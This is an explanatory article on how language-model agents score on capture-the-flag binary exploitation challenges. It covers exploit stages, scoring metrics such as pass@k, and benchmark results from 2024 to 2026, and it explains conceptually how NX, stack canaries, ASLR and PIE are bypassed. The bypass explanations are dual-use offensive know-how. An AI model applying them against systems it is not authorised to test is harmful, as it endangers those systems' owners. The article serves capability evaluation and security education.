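# How well language models solve capture-the-flag binary exploitation challenges, and what their scores show

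## What a binary exploitation challenge asks of the solver

A capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, is a computer security contest in which players recover secret strings of text, called flags, from deliberately vulnerable programs, websites and files. In jeopardy, the most common format, the organisers publish separate challenges and award points for each flag. In the attack-defence format, teams run identical services and attack one another's while keeping their own running. Jeopardy challenges fall into categories such as cryptography, web exploitation, forensics, reverse engineering and binary exploitation, which players call "pwn". To solve a pwn challenge, the player exploits a memory-corruption bug in a supplied program.

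Universities and companies have long used these contests for teaching and recruitment, and since 2023 researchers have also used them to test language models. *InterCode* (2023) turned 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest for school students, into a dataset in which each task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) collected 200 challenges from New York University's annual student competition, 39 of them pwn. They favor the format because a solver has to act in a live environment over many steps, unlike in a multiple-choice exam, and because a script can check the result by comparing two strings.

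### What the player receives and returns

NYU CTF Bench gives the model the same information a human competitor would get: the challenge's name, a short description, the files, and the host and port of a server running the program. One of its easier pwn challenges, "puffin", is worth 75 points out of a maximum of 500. It comes with the compiled program, a readme file and the description "Huff, puff, and blow that buffer over." It doesn't include source code, so the solver must first work out what the program does from the machine code.

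Other organisers give players more to work with. In *Welcome to CTF!*, a course assignment at Seoul National University, students receive both the program and its source. Their local copy contains a fake flag, and an identical program on the university's server contains the real one. Players can pause a local copy and inspect every byte of its memory, but on the server they can only send input and read what comes back, so the finished exploit has to work without that access.

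The targets are often small C or C++ programs that the organisers wrote for the event, according to *Binary Exploitation Intro* (ju256, 2023), a slide deck for newcomers to the German team KITCTF. Sometimes they are real software with a bug added, and the slides list one such challenge built on Chrome and one on Firefox. The usual objective is code execution on the challenge server, which means making the target run instructions the attacker chooses. In practice, the player tries to open a command shell there and use it to read the flag. Players normally submit only the flag, without the exploit or an explanation, so scoring is easy, but the score doesn't show how far an unsuccessful player got.

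### The stack, the heap and unchecked writes

A running program stores its code and data in one long row of bytes, each numbered with an address. CS 161's *x86 Assembly and Call Stack*, a chapter of Berkeley's security textbook, divides this row into four regions: the program's code, its constants and global variables, the heap, and the stack.

The stack holds the working data of functions that have started but not finished. Each function call adds a frame, a block that holds the function's local variables. The frame also stores the saved frame pointer, which records where the caller's frame is, and the return address, which records where in the code the program should continue once the function ends. At that point, the processor takes the return address off the stack and jumps to it. Course notes from Brown University point out that a function should not access its caller's frame, but that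 nothing in the design of 64-bit x86 processors prevents it from doing so.

The heap holds data whose size or lifetime the programmer cannot set in advance. The program requests a block, uses it and later returns it, and the allocator tracks which blocks are free. Blocks from different parts of the program can therefore sit next to each other, and the program can reuse one block for several purposes.

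A security course at POSTECH (2026), a Korean university, teaches that a program is memory-safe if every access reaches a valid object, stays within that object's bounds and happens during its lifetime. C enforces none of these conditions and leaves them to the programmer. CS 161's *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities* explains that if a programmer reserves four bytes and the code writes to the sixth, C raises no error and the write changes whatever was stored there. Such an overflow violates the bounds condition. A use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, violates the lifetime condition, and the old reference may now point to a block that holds other data.

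Suppose a function reserves a 64-byte buffer on the stack for a user's name but accepts up to 200 bytes from the network. If a user sends all 200, the first 64 fill the buffer and the other 136 overwrite the memory at higher addresses. On a 64-bit machine, if the function has no other local variables, the next eight bytes replace the saved frame pointer, the eight after those replace the return address, and the last 120 spill into the caller's frame. (Real compilers insert padding and rearrange variables, so the player has to measure the true distances.) The overflow has no visible effect until the function returns and the processor jumps to the address formed by the user's bytes. Ordinary text almost never forms the address of valid code, so the operating system stops the program and the user sees a crash.

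An overflow can also do damage without changing a return address. The CS 161 textbook gives the example of a login program that stores a variable directly after a buffer to record whether the user has entered the correct password. Writing one nonzero byte past the end of the buffer is enough to set that variable to true. The textbook adds that programs rarely have such a useful variable right after a buffer, so attackers turned to the return address, which every ordinary function call puts on the stack.

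Modern systems have several defenses against exploitation. NX stops the processor from running data as code. A stack canary is a secret value that the program checks before a function returns, because a changed value indicates an overflow. ASLR and PIE together load the program's memory at random addresses on each run. Challenge designers turn these defenses on or off to set the difficulty, and one of the first things a player does is check which are active.

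### Five stages from bug to flag

Players and researchers divide the work in slightly different ways. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama of the Japanese firm Ricerca Security at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, has the most useful division for CTF challenges: finding the bug, triggering it, leaking an address, building a primitive and reaching the goal.

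To find the bug, the solver reads the program looking for an operation that breaks the memory rules. In the toy example, the bug is the mismatch between 64 and 200. The solver then forms a hypothesis about where the program is wrong and which input would reach that place.

To confirm the suspected bug, the solver constructs an input that makes the program misbehave in the same way each time. Repeatability matters because all later work consists of small changes to this input, and if the bug fires only one time in fifty, the solver can't be sure whether a change helped. The solver finishes this step with a reliable input and a record of where its bytes end up in memory.

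An address leak makes the running program reveal one of its own memory addresses. With ASLR and PIE active, a solver who can overwrite a return address may still not know what to write there, because the address of every useful target changes from run to run. One leaked address from the current run lets the solver calculate others in the same region, because the distances between them stay fixed.

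An exploit primitive is a reusable ability gained from a bug, such as reading or writing memory at an address the attacker chooses. An overflow alone damages whatever lies next to the buffer, whereas a write primitive lets the attacker put a chosen value at a chosen address as often as needed. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark of known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, uses a grading program to test for these abilities. To check a read primitive, the program stores a random secret at a fresh address, passes that address to a function the solver has written, and checks whether the function returns the secret. It repeats the test with the heap arranged differently, so an answer that worked once by luck fails the next time.

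Primitives vary in strength, and much of the solver's work is using a weak one to gain a stronger one. CS 161 shows that writing a single byte past the end of a buffer can be enough to take over a program, if the byte lands in the right place. A read or write may also be confined to one region, in which case the solver must find a way out of it. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) treats primitives as goals in themselves. Its Linux tasks separately require a leak, a controlled read of the heap, a controlled write to the heap, and control over which instruction runs next.

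In the last stage, the solver takes control of the program by using the primitive to change a value that decides where execution goes, such as a return address or a stored function pointer. The solver must then make the program do a chosen job, which in a CTF is obtaining the flag. Lee and Brumley count these as two achievements, because a solver can redirect execution to a chosen address without getting the program to do the chosen job there.

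This order is customary but not required. In ExploitBench, the solver usually gains a confined read or write inside the JavaScript engine first and uses it to obtain the leaks. On the Windows tasks in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, ordinary programs can get the kernel addresses they need from the operating system, so the bug does not have to supply them. Whatever the route, the solver must have an address and a means of writing it before the final step.

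An exploit therefore takes more than a crash. Any wrong value written over the return address will crash the toy program, but an exploit needs the right one, which in most modern programs is not known until the program is running. A crash does show that the bug is real and that outside input can reach it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls a vulnerability "not yet an attack" and defines exploitation as turning it into concrete harm, such as unauthorised file access or code execution. In its benchmark, the solver is given an input that triggers the bug and must do the rest. ExploitBench supplies the patch that fixed the bug but no triggering input. A CTF player usually starts with neither, although the target is far smaller, so success rates on the three kinds of task measure different things.

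Fujiwara and colleagues describe a case in which an agent failed a challenge because of this difference. The target was QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, with a use-after-free bug and PIE enabled. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, used the bug to overwrite a function pointer, which let it control where execution went next. But it had skipped the leak, so it had no valid address to put into the pointer and could only produce another crash. It ran out of time while redesigning the exploit.

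The same study measured how far two agents got on 28 pwn challenges from competitions held between September 2025 and March 2026. Each agent had up to three attempts of 60 minutes per challenge, and two experienced exploit developers read the logs of the failed runs to decide where each run had stopped.

| Challenges (of 28) in which the agent … | Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | Codex CLI (GPT-5.3) |
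|---|---|---|
| found the bug | 27 | 26 |
| triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| leaked an address | 15 | 18 |
| built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

By far the largest drop comes between triggering the bug and leaking an address, and agents that got past that point usually finished. Codex CLI obtained a primitive on one more challenge than it leaked an address on, which is another sign that the order is not fixed. The models are now several generations old and the sample is small, so the totals are weak evidence of what an agent can do at the end of 2026, but the pattern is more informative. A benchmark that accepted a crash as success would have scored both agents 26 out of 28, although one captured 11 flags and the other 16. Lee and Brumley criticize earlier security benchmarks for this, and several of those benchmarks do count crashes. Pwn challenges avoid this error because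 crashing the program doesn't reveal the flag.

### How a language model takes part

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software called an agent harness to run programs. The model reads the challenge description and writes a command. The harness executes the command inside a sealed container and adds the output to the model's context, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model submits the correct flag, gives up or reaches a limit. Fujiwara and colleagues set the limit in minutes, and Lee and Brumley set it at 300 turns, where a turn is one round of model output plus one use of a tool. Another common limit is a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt.

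Models are given the same kinds of tools that human players use. The 2024 harness from Shao and colleagues provided a Linux shell with compilers, debuggers and Python, a function for creating files, and a function for checking a flag. For pwn and reverse engineering it added Ghidra, a free disassembler and decompiler from the US National Security Agency. A disassembler lists a program's machine code as individual instructions. A decompiler reconstructs something close to source code, which *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) describes as "a readable interpretation of a given binary". A debugger lets the user halt a running program at a chosen instruction and look at its memory.

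pwn.college's *Binary Exploitation and Reverse Engineering*, part of a free online course, advises students to form hypotheses about a program in the disassembler and then verify them in the debugger. A harness lets a model work the same way. With the toy program, an agent might read the decompiled function, estimate the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address, send an overlong input under the debugger and check the new return address. If the estimate was off by eight bytes, the debugger shows the error and the agent can correct it on the next attempt. Once the exploit works on the local copy, the agent runs it against the server.

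That loop changed pwn more than it changed the text-based categories. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) describe the history from the players' side in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*. They write that models first succeeded at cryptography, because its problems came as readable code and mathematics that a player could paste into a chat window. A compiled program is not readable in that way, and solving a pwn challenge meant going back and forth with a debugger, which early models could not do. Harnesses removed both obstacles by letting an agent decompile the program into readable code and operate the debugger.

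Much of what a pwn solver needs to know is not in the challenge files. The leaked address exists only during one run, and so does the exact state of the heap when the bug fires. A model has to run the program to learn them, however well it reads code. Similarly, Fujiwara and colleagues judged from their failure logs that hidden runtime state mattered more to their agents than the bug's type did.

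Evidence from older models suggests that they failed pwn challenges for reasons other than missing knowledge. For *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), Ji, Wu and colleagues wrote nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on published solutions to past challenges. GPT-4o did about equally well on pwn and cryptography, answering 88.0% and 88.6% of the questions correctly, respectively. Without the answer options, its accuracy fell to about 48% to 49% in both categories. The researchers also read logs of earlier CTF experiments and found agents that had identified the right technique but failed because a tool was missing or because they could not adjust an attempt in response to an error.

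The early solve rates fit the players' history less well. In the 2024 tests by Shao and colleagues, which gave each model five attempts per challenge, GPT-4 solved three of the 39 pwn challenges and none of the 52 in cryptography, while Claude 3 solved one in pwn and three in cryptography. These results show no early advantage for text-based categories. But the counts are too small to rank categories, and the models already had a decompiler and debuggers through a harness, so the comparison comes after the change that Macaulay and colleagues describe. Their account rests on their own competitive play, three interviews and a reading of published benchmarks. It plausibly explains why models took longer to start solving pwn challenges, but nobody has tested it by running one model on both categories with and without the tools.

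Harnesses have since become more complex. Fujiwara and colleagues suggested that agents would waste less effort if they had to complete each stage before starting the next. In November, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, described in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*. A planning agent proposes up to three routes, other agents try them in parallel, and a controlling agent lets the work advance to the next milestone only on evidence from the running program. A shared memory records established facts and failed ideas so that agents don't repeat each other's failures.

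Wang and colleagues tested how much the harness contributes by running the same model, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2, with three harnesses on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 CTF tasks from several categories. With eight hours per task and counting one run of each, the model solved 33 tasks (82.5%) with the benchmark's standard harness, 35 with a general-purpose coding harness and 39 (97.5%) with the team's own. The team's harness runs several agents at once and so can use more computation in the same eight hours, so better organisation may not explain the whole gain. Still, the harness affected the result, so a CTF score reported with only the model's name leaves out part of what produced it.

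## What counts as a solve, and how solve rates have moved

Two teams can publish different scores for the same model, harness and challenges because researchers count successes in different ways. They all start from the solve, a run in which the agent obtains the flag by exploiting the program. Exploiting a bug the organisers did not intend still counts, but finding the flag in a leftover file or a published solution does not. The scoring script only checks whether the submitted flag matches the correct one, so unless someone has read the logs, the solve rate measures how often agents submit the correct flag, however they found it.

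### Three scores from one set of logs

Suppose a model works through ten pwn challenges, A to J, five times, starting afresh each time. The logs then contain 50 attempts, with a tick marking each captured flag.

| Challenge | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 3 |
| E | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | 2 |
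| F | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 1 |
| G | – | – | ✓ | – | – | 1 |
| H, I and J (each) | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| **Flags in the run** | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 22 |

Success per attempt is the number of flags divided by the number of attempts, which here is 22 out of 50, or 44%. It estimates how often a single attempt at a challenge from this set will succeed. The model solved seven of the ten challenges at least once, or 70%, and six of the ten in its best complete run, or 60%. All three figures are correct, and any of them might appear in a headline as the solve rate.

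The 60% figure is the hardest to defend because nothing set run 2 apart in advance, so a researcher who picks it after seeing the results is partly reporting luck. "Best of five" can also mean that each challenge gets credit for its best attempt, which produces the 70% figure, so readers may need to check which meaning a report uses.

The 70% is an example of pass@k, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model attempts a challenge n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that challenge is

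pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n in the logs, all failed. It is zero if the model failed fewer than k times. The benchmark's score is the average over all its challenges. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021 to score models that write code.

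In the example with k = 2, challenge D's attempts form ten possible pairs, and only one pair consists of two failures, so D contributes 0.9. E contributes 0.7, F and G contribute 0.4 each, A, B and C contribute 1 each, and the last three contribute 0. The sum over the ten challenges is 5.4, so pass@2 is 54%. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n and gives the 44%, and with k = 5 it gives the 70%.

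If a challenge's true success rate p is known and attempts are independent, pass@k has a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a challenge one time in ten has a 41% chance of solving it within five attempts. Using a published average as p can give a badly wrong result. With the 44% average above, the formula predicts that the model will solve 94% of the challenges within five attempts, but in the logs it solved 70%. Extra attempts mostly help on challenges of middling difficulty, and only four challenges are in that range for this model. Converting between the two kinds of score therefore requires the results for each challenge.

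Whether pass@k or the success rate per attempt is more useful depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A pwn player can test an exploit many times on a local copy of the challenge, and only the final attempt against the server has to work, so a model with a low success rate per attempt and a high pass@k may still be a capable solver. If a failed attempt would alert a defender, the success rate per attempt is more informative.

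A model's average success rate can be much lower than the share of tasks it solves at least once. In a recent evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's model on ten multi-stage attack scenarios, among other tasks. The model succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, but its average success rate across them was 59%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) pools attempts differently. ExploitBench checks for 16 separate abilities on each bug, and OpenAI credits every ability the model demonstrates in any of five attempts. If one attempt demonstrated abilities 1 to 6 and another demonstrated 1 to 4 plus 7 and 8, the pooled score would be 8 out of 16, although neither attempt demonstrated more than six. A single attempt that achieves arbitrary code execution earns full credit for that bug.

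Results from only a few attempts are also noisy. A model with a true success rate of 55% on a challenge will solve it in all five of five attempts about one time in twenty. A perfect result over five attempts is therefore weak evidence that the model will nearly always solve the challenge.

### Pwn scores in 2024 and 2025

The first pwn scores were very low. Shao and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if any of a model's five attempts succeeded, so their 2024 figures are pass@5: 7.7% on pwn for GPT-4, and 2.6% each for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. These percentages are coarse because a single challenge is worth 2.6 percentage points. Across all categories, GPT-4 gave up in 38% of its failures, ran out of allowed rounds in 25% and submitted a wrong answer in 25%.

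Shao and colleagues also compared the models with human teams by competition points, giving the models five attempts at each challenge. In the 2022 final, Claude 3 scored 1,500 points, more than the median of 1,321 among 53 teams. But a challenge in this benchmark can be worth up to 500 points, so as few as three solves out of 26 could produce that total. In the 2023 final, Claude 3 scored nothing, while the human median was 945. A points total depends heavily on which few challenges a model solves.

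In 2025, Ji and colleagues tried to raise these scores with CTFAgent, a harness they ran mainly with GPT-4-Turbo. They gave it a database of lessons drawn from write-ups, which are published explanations of how players solved past challenges. When the model reads code or proposes an attack, the harness adds the most similar lessons as hints. CTFAgent also gives the model a better decompiler and a live connection to the challenge server, so it can send one line and see the reply before choosing the next. In earlier harnesses, the connection tool returned its output only after the session ended. This is a serious handicap for pwn because a leaked address is useful only during the same run, although a model could get around this by writing a script.

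CTFAgent's solves include "puffin", one of the easier challenges in the NYU benchmark. As in the login program from the CS 161 textbook, an overflow reaches a nearby variable, and making that variable nonzero is enough to get the flag. The solver doesn't need to leak an address or control which instruction runs next, so this kind of solve is evidence of much less skill than one that goes through all five stages.

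CTFAgent solved three challenges in the NYU benchmark's pwn category, for a score of 7.89%. Ji and colleagues present this as an improvement over a baseline of 5.08%, but the original table by Shao and colleagues lists GPT-4 at 7.69%, which is also three challenges. (The percentages differ because 7.89% implies a total of 38 challenges instead of 39.) CTFAgent had only one attempt at each challenge, while GPT-4 had five, so CTFAgent's success rate per attempt may well have been higher, though we can't tell by how much from the pass@5 figures.

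The scores over all categories are more flattering. CTFAgent solved 18 of the 200 challenges, and Ji and colleagues report that the baseline solved eight. An all-category score weights each category by its number of challenges, so it can double while the pwn score stays the same.

InterCode is an extreme case, with only four pwn tasks among its 100. CTFAgent with GPT-4-Turbo solved 73 of the 100 tasks, including two of the four in pwn. The researchers then ran OpenAI's o1-preview on the tasks that GPT-4-Turbo had missed, and it solved 11 more, none of them in pwn. The combined total of 84 pools the two models' solves and is almost no evidence of how well either model does binary exploitation.

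With the full harness, the model identified the bug in all four tasks and finished two. It still finished two without the write-up database, but none without the improved environment. Four tasks are too few to prove what held the model back, but the results fit other evidence that early models often understood a pwn challenge and then failed to carry out the attack.

Contest rankings can mislead in the same way, because a model can rank high while solving few pwn challenges. At picoCTF 2024, a large contest for beginners, CTFAgent solved 19 challenges, including one of the nine in pwn, and placed in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams. Human teams with the same total had done about equally badly in pwn.

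### From expert-level tasks to retired tests

The success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on such tasks for longer. It sorts the tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

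The 73% is a per-attempt success rate averaged over five runs, so the share of expert tasks the model solved at least once must be at least as high. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on the practitioner and expert levels and up to 2.5 million on the two easier ones, so comparing scores across levels doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty from that of token budget.

AISI doesn't publish what share of the expert tasks involves memory corruption, so the 73% can't be used as a pwn score. If a quarter of the tasks were pwn, a model could reach 73% by failing all of them and solving 97% of the rest, or by solving all of them and only 64% of the rest. The result is strong evidence that models had become good at hard security puzzles in general, but other sources are needed to show whether they improved as much at pwn.

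AISI soon had trouble finding tasks that were hard enough. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers AISI's suite of narrow, self-contained tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI estimates that six of them would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. These results are consistent with the 73% because AISI had since received a newer, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and a task that takes a long time is not necessarily expert-level.

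OpenAI later retired its internal capture-the-flag test. The system card for GPT-5.5 still had a section on it, but OpenAI dropped it in the GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September 2026 because it was saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that they no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI replaced it with four public benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and added two internal ones. OpenAI had used the old test to judge whether a model reached "High", the second-highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, groups OpenAI's main cyber tests under the top level, "Critical".

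Similarly, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sums up the models' cyber results by naming ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, which all use bugs in real software instead of puzzles.

OpenAI's series ended because of saturation, but it covers all categories together, so its end doesn't show that models can solve every pwn challenge. The closest thing to a current pwn score comes from Irregular, whose set of 22 short tasks includes a group called "Vulnerability Research and Exploitation". GPT-6 Astra's average success rate in that group was 100%, up from 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The group contains only some of the 22 tasks and is slightly broader than pwn, since it combines finding bugs with exploiting them. Still, the result suggests that short exploitation tasks have become easy for the best models. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the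 22 tasks at least once. It had perfect averages in exploitation and network attacks, so the two tasks it never solved must have been in the remaining group, which tests evasion.

AISI has also moved on to harder tests. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces a simulated company network in which the designers deliberately placed no route for an attacker. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, solved it in all 12 runs. Such a network tests far more than binary exploitation, so this result does not extend the pwn record either.

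### What happened in live competition

Live contests partly avoid saturation because organisers write new challenges for each event and can make them harder every year. Anthropic has entered Claude in cyber competitions to stress-test it in this way. Macaulay and three colleagues at the University of Warwick give the fullest account of how models have affected pwn at such events, in a July 2026 write-up of the 2025–26 season.

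The researchers read published benchmarks and followed public discussion on forums and chat servers. They also observed contests in cryptography, web exploitation and pwn, including DiceCTF, Insomni'hack and national qualifiers, and interviewed two experienced players and one organiser for 30 to 60 minutes each.

The researchers' main evidence on pwn comes from DiceCTF, a prominent international contest whose pwn category is reputed to be one of the hardest anywhere. They report that in the 2026 qualifiers, language models solved every pwn challenge except one, a difficult Linux kernel problem that was also the hardest in the category. They conclude that models now reliably solve most standard stack and heap challenges. They attribute this to training data, since players have published more write-ups for these challenges than for anything else in pwn.

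Their other observations also support this, though they are less specific to pwn. The leading team at Insomni'hack used AI and solved 27 of 30 challenges. Of the three it missed, one was a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically, another was a video game on a real console, and the last required players to trick the organisers in person. The researchers also ran their own agent after a university contest for beginners, whose organisers had told them that language models were not much help. The agent solved 20 challenges in under ten minutes.

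An open-contest result like "models solved almost the whole set" is hard to compare with a benchmark score, because a challenge counts as solved once any team solves it. That team may have used any model, made any number of attempts and corrected the agent whenever it went wrong. The closest benchmark equivalent would be pass@k with a very large, unknown k, pooled across many models and with an unknown amount of human help. A single agent working alone should score much lower.

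Fujiwara and colleagues tested two agents on pwn challenges from much the same season. With up to three one-hour attempts per challenge, the agents captured 39% and 57% of the flags, well below the DiceCTF rate. Challenge difficulty and newer models could explain some of the gap, but the difference in how solves are counted would produce a large gap by itself. Both results can hold, since by early 2026 the field as a whole could use models to clear nearly all of a top pwn category, while one agent with a few hours per challenge could solve about half of a mixed set.

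The benchmarks that Macaulay and colleagues cite to back up their observations provide little support for those about pwn. In the academic benchmarks, models were weaker at pwn than at text-based categories, and the AISI evaluation doesn't separate pwn from the rest. The DiceCTF account comes from one of the researchers, an experienced pwn player, and not from logs of the runs. The researchers acknowledge that their case studies are observational and that they conducted few interviews, and they add that the boundary is moving so quickly that its direction matters more than its exact position.

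The timing is also uncertain. Players reported a sudden improvement around January and February 2026, which the researchers link to longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Early models could hold 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and by 2026 some could hold nearly a million, enough for a whole challenge with its source code and a long record of tool output. But the success rate of OpenAI's models had already almost tripled by November 2025. The change players noticed may partly reflect when many teams began using agents, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

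### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring or refusals, so how far such models trail the best closed ones affects who can use these abilities. In the 2024 tests by Shao and colleagues, Mixtral and LLaMA 3 solved none of the 200 challenges, while GPT-4's results by category add up to ten solves.

Part of that gap had more to do with tool use than with exploitation. The open-weight models, unlike OpenAI's, had no built-in way to call tools, so the harness had to translate their text into commands. Shao and colleagues classified all of the open-weight models' failures as wrong answers, not as running out of rounds or giving up. A score of zero under these conditions can mean that a model could not exploit the program, that it handled the tools badly, or both.

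By November 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had solved between 33 and 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks in tests by Wang and colleagues, depending on the harness. That is far better than any closed model did on the NYU benchmark in 2024, even allowing for the different challenges. It doesn't measure the current gap between open and closed models in pwn, because Cybench mixes categories and a score of 39 out of 40 leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. Measuring that gap would take a set of pwn challenges that the best closed models cannot yet finish, with the same harness, budget and number of attempts for every model.

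## Getting past NX, stack canaries, ASLR and PIE

In the stage counts from Fujiwara and colleagues, most of the agents' failures fell between triggering a bug and leaking an address. Solvers usually need that leak because of NX, stack canaries, ASLR and PIE. Without these defenses, the toy program with the 64-byte buffer would be easy to exploit. A solver could send machine code as the input, point the return address at it, and reuse the same bytes on every run. Each defense blocks a different part of this plan but leaves the bug in place.

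### NX and the reuse of existing code

NX stops the processor from running instructions in memory that holds data. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) describes a strict version, in which the operating system marks every page of memory (usually 4,096 bytes) as writable or executable, but never both. Input always arrives in writable memory, so machine code sent as input can't run.

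The attacker can still overwrite the return address, but now has to point it at code that is already in memory. The traditional choice is the standard C library, which every Unix program loads and which contains functions for using operating system services, including one that runs a shell command. Modern attacks use return-oriented programming, according to Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll (2014) in *On the effectiveness of NX, SSP, RenewSSP and ASLR*. This technique strings together short fragments of existing code, so the attacker doesn't need to find one convenient function.

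With NX active, the solver needs the address of useful existing code instead of the address of the input. If programs always loaded at the same place, the solver could find that address in a local copy, and NX would only add some work.

### What a canary catches

The compiler places the canary between a function's local variables and the saved frame pointer. In the toy program, bytes 65 to 72 of the input would now overwrite the canary, bytes 73 to 80 the saved frame pointer and bytes 81 to 88 the return address. Just before the function returns, code that the compiler added compares the canary with a reference copy. If the two differ, it ends the program before the processor can jump to the attacker's address.

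*Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) explains that compilers that add canaries also rearrange the variables. They put large arrays closest to the canary and single variables further away, on the side that an overflow doesn't reach. This would protect the CS 161 textbook's login program, because an overflow of the password buffer would hit the canary and not the variable that records whether the password was correct. One array can still overflow into another without touching the canary. The most basic compiler option also adds canaries only to functions with character arrays of eight bytes or more.

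A stack canary only detects writes that change its value. If a bug lets the attacker write at a chosen distance from the buffer, the write can skip the canary and change the return address directly. A heap overflow doesn't touch the canary either. The check also passes if the attacker overwrites the canary with the correct value, so a solver who knows that value can include it in the overflow.

On 64-bit Linux the canary is eight bytes long, and one of them is always zero. *Stack guard canary massaging* (Weimer, 2016) shows the C standard library code that sets this byte to zero. According to a comment in Android's kernel source, the same step in the kernel "leaves 56 bits of entropy", meaning 56 random bits. The designers gave up eight random bits because a zero byte marks the end of a string in C. Functions that copy strings stop at the zero, so they can't write a whole canary, and functions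 that print strings stop there before revealing the rest, but functions that handle raw bytes don't stop at a zero.

The functions in a process usually share the same canary, so a bug anywhere in the program may reveal it. Depuydt and colleagues mention stack memory left over from an earlier function call as one place where attackers find the value. They also cite a survey that found canaries in 85% of desktop programs, so a solver who can't get past them would fail to exploit stack overflows in most ordinary software.

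### What ASLR and PIE move

The version of ASLR that Shacham and colleagues studied generates three random offsets each time a program starts, one for the program itself, one for the libraries and heap, and one for the stack.

ASLR moves the program's own code only if the programmer compiled it as a position-independent executable (PIE). Otherwise that code sits at fixed addresses, which the solver can read from the file. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll count using these addresses as a bypass that takes a single attempt and no guessing, provided the program's own code contains enough useful fragments. With both ASLR and PIE enabled, no useful code has a known address when the program starts.

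Neither setting changes the distances inside a region. The last 12 bits of each address also stay the same, because the system can only move memory in whole pages of 4,096 (2^12) bytes. An attacker who can change just the last byte of a stored address can therefore redirect it without knowing the rest. This is one of several ways to get past ASLR without a leak, but it only reaches targets close to where the original address pointed.

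### The arithmetic of guessing

A solver without a leak can try to guess the secret, which has 2^n possible values if it contains n random bits. If the secret stays the same between tries, the solver can eliminate each wrong value and needs (2^n + 1)/2 tries on average. If it changes after every try, a wrong guess rules nothing out, and the average rises to 2^n. Choosing a new layout after every crash therefore only doubles the solver's work, the same as adding one random bit.

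Shacham and colleagues tested this on the Apache web server, to which they had added an overflow of a 64-byte buffer modeled on a real bug. The server ran on 32-bit Linux with NX and ASLR, and the library's position had only 16 random bits. Apache handles requests in child processes that inherit the parent's memory layout, so the library's position stayed the same after each crash. The researchers could recognize a correct guess because the connection hung instead of closing at once. In theory the attack needed about 32,768 tries on average. Over ten trials it took an average of 216 seconds, with a range of 29 to 810.

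That is about 152 tries a second. The same pace gives these averages for other secrets:

| Secret | Possible values | Average time if it stays fixed | Average time if it changes after each try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit library position (32-bit Linux, 2004) | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 19-bit library position (large library on some 64-bit systems) | 524,288 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes |
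| 28-bit library position (usual on 64-bit Linux) | 268 million | 10 days | 20 days |
| 56-bit stack canary | 72 quadrillion | 7.5 million years | 15 million years |

The 28 bits come from *Oreo* (2024), a paper on defending ASLR against attacks through the processor's hardware. Shacham and colleagues had expected a 64-bit machine to have at least 40 bits available for randomization, too many to guess over a network without somebody noticing the attempts.

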